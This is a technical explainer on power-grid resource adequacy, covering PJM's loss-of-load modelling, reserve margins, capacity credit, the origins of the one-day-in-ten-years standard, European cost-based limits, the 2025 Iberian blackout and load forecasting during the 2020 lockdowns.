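A battery can run out, so planners must track its charge from hour to hour. When other supply falls short in PJM's simulation, customers who have agreed to cut their use do so first. Storage discharges next, generally starting with the units that can run longest, and recharges when there is power to spare. A 100 MW battery that stores 400 MWh can run at full power for only four hours of a six-hour shortage. In the study for 2027–28, supply fell short for about four hours on the average winter day with a shortage, and for 18 hours on the worst.

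The planners take wind and solar output from the same past day as the plant outages. This preserves the links between them, so if many gas plants failed on a windless, freezing morning, the model simulates the low wind output and the failures together. If a wind or solar farm is too new to have records, the planners estimate what it would have produced in that day's weather.

Drawing each day separately makes bad days cluster less in the simulation than in reality, where repairs can take days and cloudy days tend to follow one another. Ming and colleagues expect this to have little effect for now. It will matter more once the grid relies on a lot of storage, because batteries that empty on the first day of a long cold spell may not be able to recharge before the second.

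PJM assumes that its neighbours can supply emergency imports equal to 1.5 percent of its peak load, a figure it has used for several years. It does not simulate those neighbours.

### From the target to a reserve margin

Planners work backwards from the target LOLE to set a requirement. PJM keeps the list of plants fixed and raises or lowers the annual peak until LOLE is 0.1 days a year. This gives the highest peak those plants can serve without exceeding the target.

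Rocha-Garrido (2026), a PJM planner, presented the results for June 2029 to May 2030 in *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)*. The plants that PJM expects to have, including storage and customers' promised cuts, add up to 203,004 MW. They can serve a peak of 166,521 MW. After subtracting the assumed imports, the required margin is

203,004 ÷ 166,521 − 1 − 0.015 = 20.4 percent.

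PJM forecasts a peak of 171,530 MW for that year, so a 20.4 percent margin would require about 206,500 MW of capacity, 3,500 MW more than PJM expects to have. In August 2026, Rocha-Garrido asked a committee of PJM's members to endorse the margin. PJM planned to do its next calculation, for 2030–31, in December 2026 or January 2027.

A higher margin doesn't make the grid more reliable if the added plants are less useful in a shortage. In its 2025 study, PJM projected that the required margin would rise from 20.0 percent in 2027–28 to 32.7 percent in 2035–36, with LOLE at 0.1 throughout. It expected the plants replacing retired ones to contribute less per megawatt when supply is short.

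### Capacity credit

Planners therefore need to know how much each kind of plant contributes to reliability, which they usually measure by its effective load carrying capability (ELCC). ELCC is the constant extra load that a grid could serve after adding a plant without becoming less reliable. If a new 100 MW plant allows the grid to serve 60 MW more, its ELCC is 60 MW, or 60 percent of its capacity.

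PJM measures reliability for this purpose by expected unserved energy (EUE), the energy per year that customers want and do not get. Suppose each megawatt of a new plant reduces EUE by *a* megawatt-hours a year, and each megawatt from an imaginary plant that never fails reduces it by *b*. Adding Δ*x* megawatts of the real plant reduces EUE by about *a*Δ*x*, while adding a constant load of *L* megawatts raises it by about *bL*. The two changes cancel when

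*L* ÷ Δ*x* = *a* ÷ *b*.

The ratio *a* ÷ *b* is therefore the plant's ELCC. *A Gradient-Based Capacity Accreditation Framework in Resource Adequacy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for small additions under fairly mild conditions, though storage needs extra checks because its contribution depends on how operators use it.

In its 2025 study, PJM calculated the credit for ordinary gas turbines starting from a system with an LOLE of 0.1 and an EUE of 1,809.3 MWh a year. Adding 100 MW of perfect capacity cut EUE by 40.6 MWh, and adding 100 MW of the turbines cut it by 24.7 MWh. The turbines' credit was therefore 24.7 ÷ 40.6, or 61 percent.

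On a grid without storage, a plant's credit is simply its average availability during shortages. In the ten-unit example with one cold day, a small new plant with the same outage rates would be available 95 percent of the time over the year. But 55 percent of the shortage risk falls on the cold day, when it would be available only 80 percent of the time. Its credit is

0.45 × 95 + 0.55 × 80 = 87 percent.

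With storage, hours before a shortage count too, because extra power in those hours lets batteries save their charge.

These are PJM's ratings from its two most recent calculations:

| Type of capacity | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% |
| Customers who agree to cut their use | 91% | 90% |
| Coal | 85% | 84% |
| Gas turbine that can also burn oil | 79% | 76% |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 78% | 75% |
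| Other gas turbine | 67% | 59% |
| Storage, 10 hours | 78% | 76% |
| Storage, 4 hours | 59% | 57% |
| Offshore wind | 60% | 65% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 10% | 7% |

Most of the risk in PJM's simulations comes in winter, especially on cold mornings and evenings, when solar panels produce little and gas plants break down more often. The rating for ordinary gas turbines fell by eight points in one update, mainly because the new calculation put more of the risk in winter.

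One resource's rating can also depend on the rules for another. PJM used to count customers' promised cuts in electricity use only during certain hours. When it began counting them around the clock, their rating rose from 69 to 92 percent between the studies for 2026–27 and 2027–28. The rating for four-hour storage rose from 50 to 58 percent, because those cuts now covered more of the hours in which batteries would otherwise have run down. The ratings apply to the next megawatt added, and a large addition can change them. If a region builds enough batteries to prevent most four-hour shortages, the remaining shortages will be longer, and another four-hour battery will contribute less.

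PJM buys capacity in credited megawatts. The plants in the 2029–30 calculation have an average rating of 76.68 percent, so the requirement is

1.204 × 0.7668 = 0.923 times the forecast peak.

The requirement can be below the annual peak because the peak usually comes in summer, while most of the simulated shortages come in winter, when load is often lower. Ming and colleagues compared PJM's requirement for 2027–28, 152,036 MW, with the average load in the hours that matter most for shortages, 153,189 MW.

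### The inputs that planners have to choose

Running more simulations reduces sampling error but not errors in the inputs. Several of PJM's inputs depend on judgement, and some of these have a large effect on the result.

**Weather years.** Ming and colleagues report that most studies use at least 20 years of weather and that some use more than 80. A longer record contains more extremes, but its older years may not represent today's climate. The choice of years matters because a few harsh ones can account for most of the risk. In an extreme case, suppose LOLE is 0.1 days per year and only one of 31 weather years causes any shortages. That year must average 3.1 shortage days. If planners added another 31 years that caused no shortages, LOLE would fall to 0.05 without any change to the grid.

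PJM's 1.2 percent load error covers the daily errors of its load model when the weather and the number of customers are known. It does not cover errors in forecasting how many customers there will be. PJM's 2025 study used a peak forecast of 176,094 MW for 2029–30. A year later, the forecast was 2.6 percent lower, at 171,530 MW.

Without the imports assumed from neighbouring systems, PJM's required margin would be 1.5 percentage points higher, or about 2,600 MW for 2029–30. A fixed import figure is simple, but neighbours may have the least power to spare when a cold spell covers several regions at once. Ming and colleagues suggest varying the figure by season and time of day.

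Gas and coal plants can usually produce more in cold air, but PJM limited them to their summer ratings all year. In a test that used winter ratings and left out transmission limits, winter capacity rose by 8,561 MW, winter unserved energy fell by a third and the required margin fell by 1.1 percent (presumably percentage points). Including transmission limits would reduce these gains.

**Matching outages to weather.** Ming and colleagues found an inconsistency that made the grid look safer than it was. When PJM shifted a year's weather by a few days, it changed the load but not the set of past days it drew outages from. The simulation could therefore combine the high load of a severe cold spell with the plant outages of a mild day. Without any shift, it produced more than twice as many shortage days as the average across all 13 versions. When PJM tested a correction, the required margin rose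 by 3.3 percent, again presumably percentage points. This effect is much larger than the sampling error, and simulating more years would not have revealed it.

PJM has good outage data only from 2012 onward, and very cold days are rare. Its planners merged the six coldest weather groups because some of them contained no days since 2012. The merged group has 18 days since 1993, but only seven of them have outage data. For each very cold day, the simulation picks one of these seven at random, with equal probability, and uses its outages, although the seven days differ greatly. At 7 a.m. on 7 January 2014, 77 percent of the capacity of PJM's fuel-burning and nuclear plants was available, compared with 97 percent at the same hour on 30 January 2019. In the study for 2027–28, the outages of that one day in 2014 account for 36 percent of all simulated shortage hours, and those of 24 December 2022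 account for another 21 percent.

Some owners may have protected their plants against cold since then, so the record may overstate the risk. Ming and colleagues suggest giving old outages less weight as new cold spells provide evidence, partly because owners have less reason to improve their plants if the calculation ignores the improvements. But if planners assume improvements before a severe cold spell has tested them, they replace limited evidence with their own judgement. The group contains only seven days, so a single new cold spell could noticeably change the required margin.

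## Where one day in ten years came from and what it leaves out

PJM and most other North American planners aim for an LOLE of 0.1 days a year. Billinton and Chu, in *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods*, searched engineering papers from the 1940s to the 1960s for the origin of that target. They identified who first proposed it but found no calculation behind it.

### How the number became a convention

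American engineers had been discussing probability methods since about 1933. The subject took shape in 1947, when four papers at a conference in Chicago proposed ways to calculate the risk that generator breakdowns would leave a utility short of power. None of the four set a target. Calabrese worked through examples with daily shortage probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, or one day in about 3, 27 and 274 years, and did not choose between them. Seelye thought that a shortage every 20, 30 or 50 years might be reasonable. Loane and Watchorn accepted anything from one day in 27 years to one in 88, and implied that one day in 8.66 years would perhaps be undesirable. All of them wrote that the choice should depend on judgement and local conditions.

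Three years later, Watchorn had changed his mind and believed that one day in 8 to 10 years was reasonable. His worked example used 8.66 years. That same year, Calabrese suggested one day in 50 years, and Watchorn replied that one day in ten years was "both reasonable and adequate", citing three of his own papers. Billinton and Chu checked those papers and found that he recommended the figure in them but didn't explain how he arrived at it.

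Watchorn specified that his 1950 figure applied to calculations that included errors in the load forecast. In the ten-unit example above, including such errors doubled LOLE, which would move the same grid from one day in ten years to one day in five without any change to its plants. Some of the roughly threefold drop from 27 years to 8.66 could therefore reflect a fuller calculation instead of a lower standard. But this is a guess, because he gave no reasons for the change.

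Other engineers in the 1950s used one day in 7 years, one day in 14.6 years, or one shortage in 5 years. Kirchmayer and colleagues adopted one day in ten years in 1957 but wanted a better standard that would weigh the cost of shortages against the cost of preventing them. Watchorn answered, again without a calculation, that one in ten was already close to what such a standard would give. By 1960 he was calling it generally accepted, though he conceded that the chance to save money might justify breaking with tradition. From about then on, nearly every paper used it. Half a century later, Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011), in *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, looked for a justification and found only that customers were used to roughly that level of reliability.

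The standard has stayed at one day in ten years, but the way it is calculated has changed. A 1958 paper counted only the 253 weekdays in a year, so its standard allowed a shortage probability of 0.040 percent per day, compared with 0.027 percent if all 365 days count. Billinton and Chu warn that a study's result depends heavily on which risks it includes. If planners add a risk to the model and keep the limit at 0.1 days per year, they have to build more plants, which makes the standard stricter even though no one decided to tighten it.

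### What a count of days leaves out

LOLE does not record how large a shortage is or how long it lasts. Consider a shortfall of 100 MW that lasts an hour, and one of 20,000 MW that lasts a full day:

| Measure | 100 MW for an hour | 20,000 MW for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a shortage | 1 | 1 |
| Hours with a shortage | 1 | 24 |
| Separate shortages | 1 | 1 |
| Energy not supplied | 100 MWh | 480,000 MWh |

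By ERCOT's rule of thumb of 250 homes per megawatt, the small shortage cuts off 25,000 homes and the large one 5 million, but each uses up the whole ten-year allowance.

Each row of the table has an expected value that planners can calculate. For days it is LOLE, for hours it is loss-of-load hours (LOLH), and for energy it is expected unserved energy (EUE). The expected number of separate shortages has a name too, loss-of-load frequency. In a model that works in whole hours,

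LOLH = number of separate shortages × their average length.

LOLE does not determine how often shortages happen or how long they last. Looney and colleagues showed this on their 32-unit test grid, where LOLE does not change and LOLH stays at 9.39 hours a year however quickly the units break down and recover. But at half the normal speed the grid has 1.85 shortages a year, averaging 5.1 hours, and at double speed it has 2.37, averaging 4.0 hours. A large enough battery with four hours of storage could just about cover the average shortage at double speed, but it would run out about an hour early at half speed.

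Even so, planners often treat LOLE as a count of shortages. *Relationship between Loss of Load Expectation and Frequency of Load Loss Events* (Singh, 2026) quotes a MISO presentation that uses LOLE "to capture frequency of events". But a shortage from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. counts as two days, and three separate shortages on one afternoon count as one day.

Expected unserved energy (EUE) comes closest to measuring harm, but it is still an average. An EUE of 1,000 MWh a year could mean a shortage of 1,000 MWh every year or one of 100,000 MWh once a century. EUE also counts an hour without power for 24 homes the same as a day without power for one, although a family without power for a day in January may be in danger.

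The standard also doesn't account for the size of the grid. In the experience of Carden and colleagues, who are consultants, an average shortage amounts to about 1 percent of load on a large grid and about 5 percent on a small one. If both grids meet the standard of one shortage in ten years and neither rotates cuts, a customer on the large grid would lose power about once in 1,000 years and a customer on the small grid about once in 200.

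### Days and hours

Some planners have wrongly converted one day in ten years into 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues (2021) explain the error in *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric*, written on behalf of a working group of the engineers' association IEEE. They trace the confusion to 1947, when Calabrese described a count of days as a "loss of load duration". The confusion did little harm while engineers had only one load figure for each day, but it misled planners once computers could check every hour.

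The limit of 0.1 days a year allows, on average, one day with a shortage in ten years, whether the shortage that day lasts one hour or 24, while the limit of 2.4 hours a year allows 24 one-hour shortages on different days over the same period. The two limits are equivalent only if every shortage lasts a full calendar day. Otherwise, the limit in days is stricter. In PJM's simulations, winter shortage days average about four hours of shortage. At that length, 2.4 hours a year amounts to 0.6 shortage days a year, six times the limit in days.

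That difference is expensive. Carden and colleagues simulated a grid with a peak of about 36,000 MW. It needed a reserve margin of 14.5 percent to keep to 0.1 shortages a year, but only 10 percent to keep to 2.4 hours, a gap of about 1,600 MW. (They counted shortages instead of shortage days, which are nearly the same if most shortages begin and end within a day.)

Two studies can also use the same unit but count different events. Some models record a shortage as soon as the operator can't maintain its full operating reserves, while others record one only when customers lose power. Carden and colleagues estimated that input choices alone could move a target margin by eight percentage points.

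Confusingly, European planners use the name LOLE for hours. The *European Resource Adequacy Assessment* (2025) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, defines it as the average number of hours with unserved energy in a simulated year, which North Americans would call LOLH. In the Pacific Northwest, planners count years with at least one shortage.

### Targets derived from costs

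Under European Union rules, a government that pays power plants to be available must have a reliability standard and calculate it from two costs. The first, the value of lost load, is what a megawatt-hour is worth to the customers who don't get it, and governments estimate it mainly from surveys. The second, the cost of new entry, is the yearly income that a megawatt of dependable new capacity needs to pay for itself.

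An extra megawatt reduces unserved energy by one megawatt-hour in each hour of shortage. Over a year it therefore saves customers

LOLH × value of lost load.

Building more makes sense as long as this exceeds the yearly cost of the megawatt. The two are equal when

LOLH = cost of new entry ÷ value of lost load,

which is the formula that Elia (2024), the Belgian grid operator, gives for the target. It also explains why Europeans count hours, since a count of days would not show how much energy the extra megawatt delivers.

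Spain adopted its standard in July 2025. According to Red Eléctrica's *Spanish peninsular power system National Resource Adequacy Assessment* (2025), the government valued lost load at €22,879 per MWh and set the limit at 1.5 hours a year. The formula implies a capacity cost of about €34,000 per megawatt per year. That figure is for existing gas plants because the regulator concluded they were the cheapest way to get the capacity Spain needed. The regulator's estimates ranged from 1.12 to 1.82 hours, and the government took the average.

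The value of lost load is the weak point because the choice of method for estimating it can change the result fivefold, according to ACER (2024), the EU agency for energy regulators. With the same capacity cost, a value five times as high would cut Spain's limit to 18 minutes a year, and a value a fifth as high would raise it to 7.5 hours. Countries also apply the common method inconsistently, and ACER (2026) has commissioned its own cost study. The formula is also a simplification that, as ENTSO-E acknowledged during a consultation on the method, doesn't capture every feature of each national grid. Commenters had pointed to imports and to resources with limited energy, such as a battery that runs out halfway through a shortage.

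So a standard derived from costs still contains a lot of judgement, but anyone who thinks €22,879 is too high can recalculate the limit with a lower figure, which isn't possible with one day in ten years.

The limits in use differ in kind as well as in size:

| Place | What the limit counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most of North America | Days with a shortage | 0.1 a year |
| Great Britain | Hours with a shortage | 3 a year |
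| Spain | Hours with a shortage | 1.5 a year |
| Australia | Energy that customers want and do not get | 0.002% of the total |

If a shortage day has four hours of shortage, the North American limit of one day in ten years equals 0.4 hours a year, more than seven times as strict as the British limit of three hours a year. Under the cost formula, three hours is the right limit if a megawatt of capacity costs as much per year as three megawatt-hours of lost load.

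Australia's limit is the only one in the table that depends on how many megawatts are missing. On a grid with an average load of 50,000 MW, its 0.002 percent limit allows a shortfall of 8,760 MWh a year. The 100 MW shortfall uses about 1 percent of that, and the 20,000 MW shortfall uses 55 years' worth.

Hours of shortage and unserved energy can also change by different amounts in real forecasts. In its own scenario for Spain, Red Eléctrica projected 4.08 hours of shortage in 2028 and 2.41 hours in 2030, a drop of 41 percent. Unserved energy fell by only 14 percent, from 6.04 to 5.22 GWh, because the average shortfall grew from about 1,500 to 2,200 MW. A limit on hours alone would reflect the shorter duration but not the larger average shortfall. Texas limits how often shortages occur, how long they last and how large they are.

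Assumptions about future construction matter even more. The European assessment's estimate for Spain in 2030 was 0.28 hours, well within the country's limit. Red Eléctrica's estimate was 2.41 hours, well over the limit, mainly because it counted only new storage projects that had already secured public support and assumed more breakdowns at gas plants.

### Whether one in ten buys too much capacity

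The main argument against the North American standard also comes from the cost formula. James Wilson asked in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Reconsidering Resource Adequacy, Part 1* (2010) whether the standard had outlived its usefulness, and Carden and colleagues made the usual case with round numbers. A gas turbine costs about $100,000 per megawatt per year. If lost load is worth $20,000 per MWh, the last turbine has to prevent five hours of shortage a year to be worth its cost. On the grid they simulated, the one-in-ten standard left only 0.3 hours of shortage a year to prevent, so another turbine would be worth its cost only if customers valued lost load at about $330,000 per MWh.

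Carden and colleagues reply that most of the cost of scarcity comes from running the most expensive plants and buying from neighbours at extreme prices, rather than from lost load. During the California energy crisis of 2000–2001, utilities cut a total of about 8,000 MWh on six days. Even at $10,000 per MWh, that is only $80 million, while estimates of the crisis's total cost run to about $50 billion. In their simulation, the cheapest reserve margin was 9 percent when they counted only lost load and the cost of turbines, and 12 percent when they also counted expensive power.

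That answers about half of the objection. The one-in-ten standard required a margin of 14.5 percent on the same grid, still above the cheapest level. Carden and colleagues defend a higher margin as insurance against very expensive years, and argue that on some grids one in ten requires too small a margin. But part of what customers pay in a scarce hour is extra profit for power sellers. That profit is a cost to customers but not to society as a whole, and leaving it out would bring the cheapest margin back down towards 9 percent.

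Another defence relies on the risks that a model omits. Ontario Hydro, then the province's utility, compared reserve margins from 18 to 38 percent, using surveys of what blackouts cost its customers. Billinton and Chu report that the total cost hardly changed over a wide range near the minimum. It rose steeply below that range as blackouts became more common, and only slowly above it as plants were added. Ontario's planners knew that their model left some risks out, and they chose the more reliable end of the flat range because a slight excess of capacity costs far less than a slight shortage. A 1978 study of four American utilities found similarly flat cost curves.

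This is a good argument for leaning towards caution, and the flaw in how PJM matched outages to weather is an example of what a model can miss. However, a planner could use the argument to defend almost any margin, because it provides no way to determine how much extra capacity is enough. It also depends on the additional plants working when the omitted risk occurs. If cold disables gas plants together, some of the extra ones will fail with the rest.

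### Whether anyone can test the target

The obvious test is to wait and count shortages. Treat them as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive independently and at a constant average rate. With a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of *T* years without a shortage is e^(−0.1*T*). For ten years this is 37 percent. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1, one needs a clean record long enough that a rate of 0.1 would produce it at most 5 percent of the time:

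e^(−0.1*T*) ≤ 0.05, so *T* ≥ ln 20 ÷ 0.1 = 30 years.

If a single shortage occurs along the way, the requirement rises to 47 years.

Even a good grid can easily fail such a test:

| True rate of shortages | Chance of 10 clean years | Chance of 30 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | 90% | 74% |
| 1 in 20 years | 61% | 22% |
| 1 in 10 years | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 5 years | 14% | 0.2% |

A grid that is twice as reliable as the standard requires has only a 22 percent chance of passing. If a grid has twice the permitted risk, there is still a 14 percent chance that it will go a decade without a shortage, and its operator could easily take that as proof of success.

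Real shortages cluster, which makes the test longer. If each cold spell that causes shortages does so on two days, a limit of 0.1 days a year allows one such spell every 20 years on average, and the test takes 60 years without a shortage. Over that time the plants and customers change, and perhaps the climate does too, so the early years are weak evidence about the present grid. Combining the records of many grids gives more data, but neighbouring grids share their weather, and a good average could hide one badly planned grid.

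Texas has had too few load-shedding episodes to estimate their rate precisely. ERCOT has ordered load shedding in four episodes over the 37 years since December 1989, or about one every nine years. A 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from one episode in 34 years to one in less than four years. Counting episodes also gives the 500 MW cut of 1989 the same weight as the cut of February 2021, which was forty times as large.

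Planners can instead test parts of the model by comparing forecasts with actual load, and assumed breakdown rates with recorded ones. They can also study near misses, which are more common than shortages. Carden and colleagues note that most regions have no recent shortages to check a model against, so they checked theirs against the cost of emergency power. They ran the model with one past year's actual load and breakdowns, then compared the costs it calculated with what the utility had paid.

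ENTSO-E's *Country Comments* (2025) describes a near miss in Spain in December 2024. The weather was cold, renewable output was low and many plants had broken down, so Red Eléctrica called on customers to cut their use on two evenings. A model that greatly underestimates how often such evenings occur is probably wrong. But a model can estimate their frequency correctly and still misjudge severe cold spells, where most of the risk lies, because plants may then fail in ways they don't in ordinary cold.

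### A blackout with power to spare

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power completely, although neither was short of electricity. Minutes earlier, mainland Spain was generating 32.4 GW against a load of 25.2 GW, according to Agora Energiewende, a German think tank. It was exporting 3.8 GW and using another 3 GW to pump water uphill for storage. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reported that short-term checks had found enough capacity to meet expected demand.

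The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. A 49-member expert panel identified several interacting causes (ENTSO-E, 2026). Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between lines and machines without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises voltage unless other equipment absorbs it. The measures operators used that morning to calm swings in the grid also reduced the load on its lines. Many wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when voltage changed, and some conventional plants adjusted theirs less than the rules required. Operators had to switch on the dedicated absorbing equipment by hand, and about 42 percent of it was still off when the collapse began.

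ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation near Granada disconnected. Another 727 MW followed at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. Plants that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and more plants disconnected to protect their equipment. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had opened and frequency was falling. Relays cut off customers automatically, as they would in a shortage. But cutting load further reduces the current on the lines, which tends to raise voltage, and it could not stop the collapse. Spain did not have its whole grid back until four the next morning.

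This was a failure of operational security, and an adequacy model would have recorded no shortage on 28 April. Ten weeks later Spain set its limit of 1.5 hours a year, which addresses the separate risk of a supply shortage. The panel's recommendations concern voltage control, power swings, the settings at which generators disconnect, emergency plans and restarting the grid.

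## The pandemic lockdowns of 2020

In March 2020, governments across Europe and much of the United States closed offices, shops and schools and told people to stay at home. Electricity demand fell within days. Forecasts that had usually been within 1 or 2 percent of actual load were now far too high, and the grids did not run short of power.

### How far demand fell

To measure the drop, researchers had to estimate what demand would have been in the same weather without the pandemic. *Power and the Pandemic* (Buechler, Powell and colleagues, 2020) did this for 58 countries and regions. Demand fell the most in Italy and India, to an average of 26 percent below the estimate in late March. Many regions of the United States and Canada were in a group where demand fell by about 7 percent at most, while Florida, Australia and Scandinavia were in a group where it fell by about 2 percent.

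In the first two weeks of lockdown, electricity demand in France was 15 to 20 percent lower than in an ordinary March, according to Degremont and Beeker (2020), who cite the French grid operator, RTE. Simple comparisons with earlier years suggested that demand in northern Italy fell by more than 40 percent, but *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021) estimates the drop at 35 percent after adjusting for weather. Italy's first restrictions, on 23 February, had no visible effect on load there, but the order of 9 March did, especially on working days.

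*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (Ruan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much daily peaks fell on seven US grids. The average fall in April was 8 percent, ranging from 3.4 percent in Texas to 10.2 percent in New York and on MISO's grid. By June the average was 3 percent, though New York's was still 7 percent.

The daily pattern of demand changed too. With offices and many factories closed, weekday load curves in the hardest-hit countries, including France and Italy, came to resemble weekend ones.

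### Why the models kept predicting ordinary days

Électricité de France's additive model relies on the calendar, the temperature, and the load of the day before and the week before. A stay-at-home order changes neither the calendar nor the temperature, so the parts of the model that use them kept predicting the load of a normal working day.

Past load reflected the drop, but it determined only part of the forecast. In the invented example for a Tuesday evening, the weights were 0.6 for the day before and 0.2 for the week before. Suppose load falls by 10,000 MW overnight and stays at the lower level. The first day's forecast is 10,000 MW too high. From the second day, the previous day's load lowers the forecast by 6,000 MW, which leaves an error of 4,000 MW. From the eighth day, the previous week's load lowers it by another 2,000 MW. The last 2,000 MW of error remains as long as the lockdown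 lasts, because the rest of the forecast comes from terms that haven't changed.

The weights for individual weekdays added to the problem. Load normally rises from Sunday to Monday as businesses open, and the model's weight for Mondays includes that rise. During lockdown, most of the rise disappeared, but the model kept adding it.

Obst and colleagues found that the model's MAPE rose from 1.39 percent before lockdown to 4.83 percent in the first month. It then fell to 3.12 percent from mid-April to 7 June, which included the first weeks of reopening. Experts at the company had to correct the forecasts by hand.

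### Correcting the French model as new data arrived

Obst and colleagues then tested ways to make the model correct itself, using half-hourly French load from January 2012 to 7 June 2020. They counted 16 March as the first day of lockdown, although it officially began at midday on the 17th, because people had already changed their behaviour.

One of their methods was a Kalman filter, a procedure that updates an estimate each time a new measurement arrives. They kept the shape of every curve fixed and let the filter adjust only ten numbers, a constant and one multiplier for each of the model's nine effects. Each half-hour of the day has its own model, so each filter gets one new measurement a day. It then goes through these steps:

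1. It forecasts load with the current multipliers.
2. When the actual load is known, it calculates the error.
3. It works out what share of the error to correct, called the gain. The gain is high if the multipliers are uncertain and load has little random noise.
4. It adjusts the multipliers by that share, changing the most uncertain ones most.
5. It reduces the uncertainty, because it has one more measurement, and then adds a little back in case customers' habits are changing.

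With only one number to adjust, a correction in megawatts, the mathematics is short. If *P* is the variance of the correction (its uncertainty), σ² the variance of the random noise, and *Q* the uncertainty added each day, then

gain *K* = *P* ÷ (*P* + σ²)

new correction = old correction + *K* × (actual load − forecast)

new *P* = (1 − *K*) × *P* + *Q*.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and load again drops by 10,000 MW and stays there. The table shows the remaining error in three invented cases, excluding the noise.

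| Setting | Gain on the first day | Error on day 2 (MW) | Error on day 8 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static: the correction is known to within about 100 MW, and *Q* is zero | 1% | 9,900 | 9,350 |
| Dynamic: *Q* is the square of 316 MW | 27% | 7,300 | 1,100 |
| Static with a break: uncertainty jumps to 10,000 MW when lockdown begins | 99% | 100 | 14 |

In normal times, a high gain makes forecasts worse by overreacting to random errors. With a gain of 27 percent, a random miss of 1,000 MW moves the next day's forecast by 270 MW. The break avoids this by raising the uncertainty only once, after which the gain falls again, but someone has to specify when the break occurred.

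Their other main method was fine-tuning. Each day they started from the coefficients fitted before lockdown and took 50 to 100 small steps that reduced the squared error on the lockdown days so far. So few steps keep the coefficients close to their old values, which helps because a month of lockdown provides only about 30 measurements for each half-hour. Almost all the change was in the weights on past load. The weights for working days fell, most of all for Mondays, and the weight for Saturdays rose, because Fridays were no longer much busier than Saturdays.

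Both methods need data from the lockdown, so neither helps on the first day. Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues built a similar model for Italy and fine-tuned it on Italian data up to 15 March. They scaled the resulting changes to the size of the French grid and added them to the French model. Over the first two days of the French lockdown, the corrected model had a root mean square error of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the uncorrected model.

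They also averaged the forecasts of twelve models, giving more weight to those that had recently done well. One of the twelve treated every day as a Saturday. The table gives each method's MAPE.

| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, uncorrected | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, static | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
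| Kalman filter, dynamic | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, static with a break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Kalman filter, dynamic with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes from Italy only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Changes from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted average of all twelve | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

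The static filter barely improved on the uncorrected model until it was given the date of the break. The Italian changes helped at first but later made the forecast worse than no correction at all, because demand recovered faster in Italy than in France. The Saturday model was poor on its own, but including it lowered the average's error in the first month from 3.01 to 2.54 percent because it predicted too little load while the others predicted too much.

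Even the lowest error for the first month was about twice the normal level. Obst and colleagues ran these tests afterwards, with measured temperatures and a start date chosen in hindsight, so a forecaster working at the time would probably have done somewhat worse.

### Mobility data and the errors in New York

In *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) found that the published forecasts for Germany and California were still much too high in April, after a month of manual adjustment. Treating every day as a weekend closed only part of the gap. They proposed that load forecasts include phone location data, which measure more directly how many people are staying at home.

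Ruan, Yu and colleagues tested the idea on day-ahead forecasts for New York City. They took three common models and added a linear correction based on the previous day's mobility, which they fitted to the errors made during lockdown. These are the average errors:

| Model | Before lockdown (1 January to 21 March) | During lockdown (21 March to 30 June) | During lockdown, updated with new load data | During lockdown, with mobility data |
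|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.10% | 8.63% | 8.73% | 5.25% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 2.84% | 8.20% | 8.20% | 6.15% |
| Support vector machine | 4.54% | 10.79% | 10.69% | 6.84% |

The errors of the neural network and the random forest almost tripled. Adding mobility data reduced the errors by two to four percentage points, but updating the models with new load data made almost no difference. In France, by contrast, updating worked. A likely reason is that the French filter had only ten numbers to adjust, and a few weeks of data can shift those much more easily than they can shift a large model fitted to years of ordinary days.

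Part of the gain may also have come from fitting a correction to the lockdown errors, regardless of which data it used. When Ruan, Yu and colleagues used electricity prices instead of mobility, they still recovered 1.6 to 3.5 points.

Results for New York state are less favourable to mobility data. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, tested three neural networks whose errors rose from about 3 percent to between 4.5 and 5.3 percent after the stay-at-home order. Training them only on weekends from before the order reduced the errors to about 4 percent. Wang and Wang report a slight improvement from mobility data, but they compare all three networks with the worst of the original post-order errors, 5.32 percent. Two of the three did worse with mobility data than without it. Counts of COVID-19 cases made the forecasts worse still.

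The same fall in mobility can also affect load differently in different places. Buechler and colleagues found that visits to workplaces fell by roughly half almost everywhere, including in Florida, where electricity use did not visibly change. A forecaster therefore needs local load data from the lockdown to know how much a given fall in mobility changes load.

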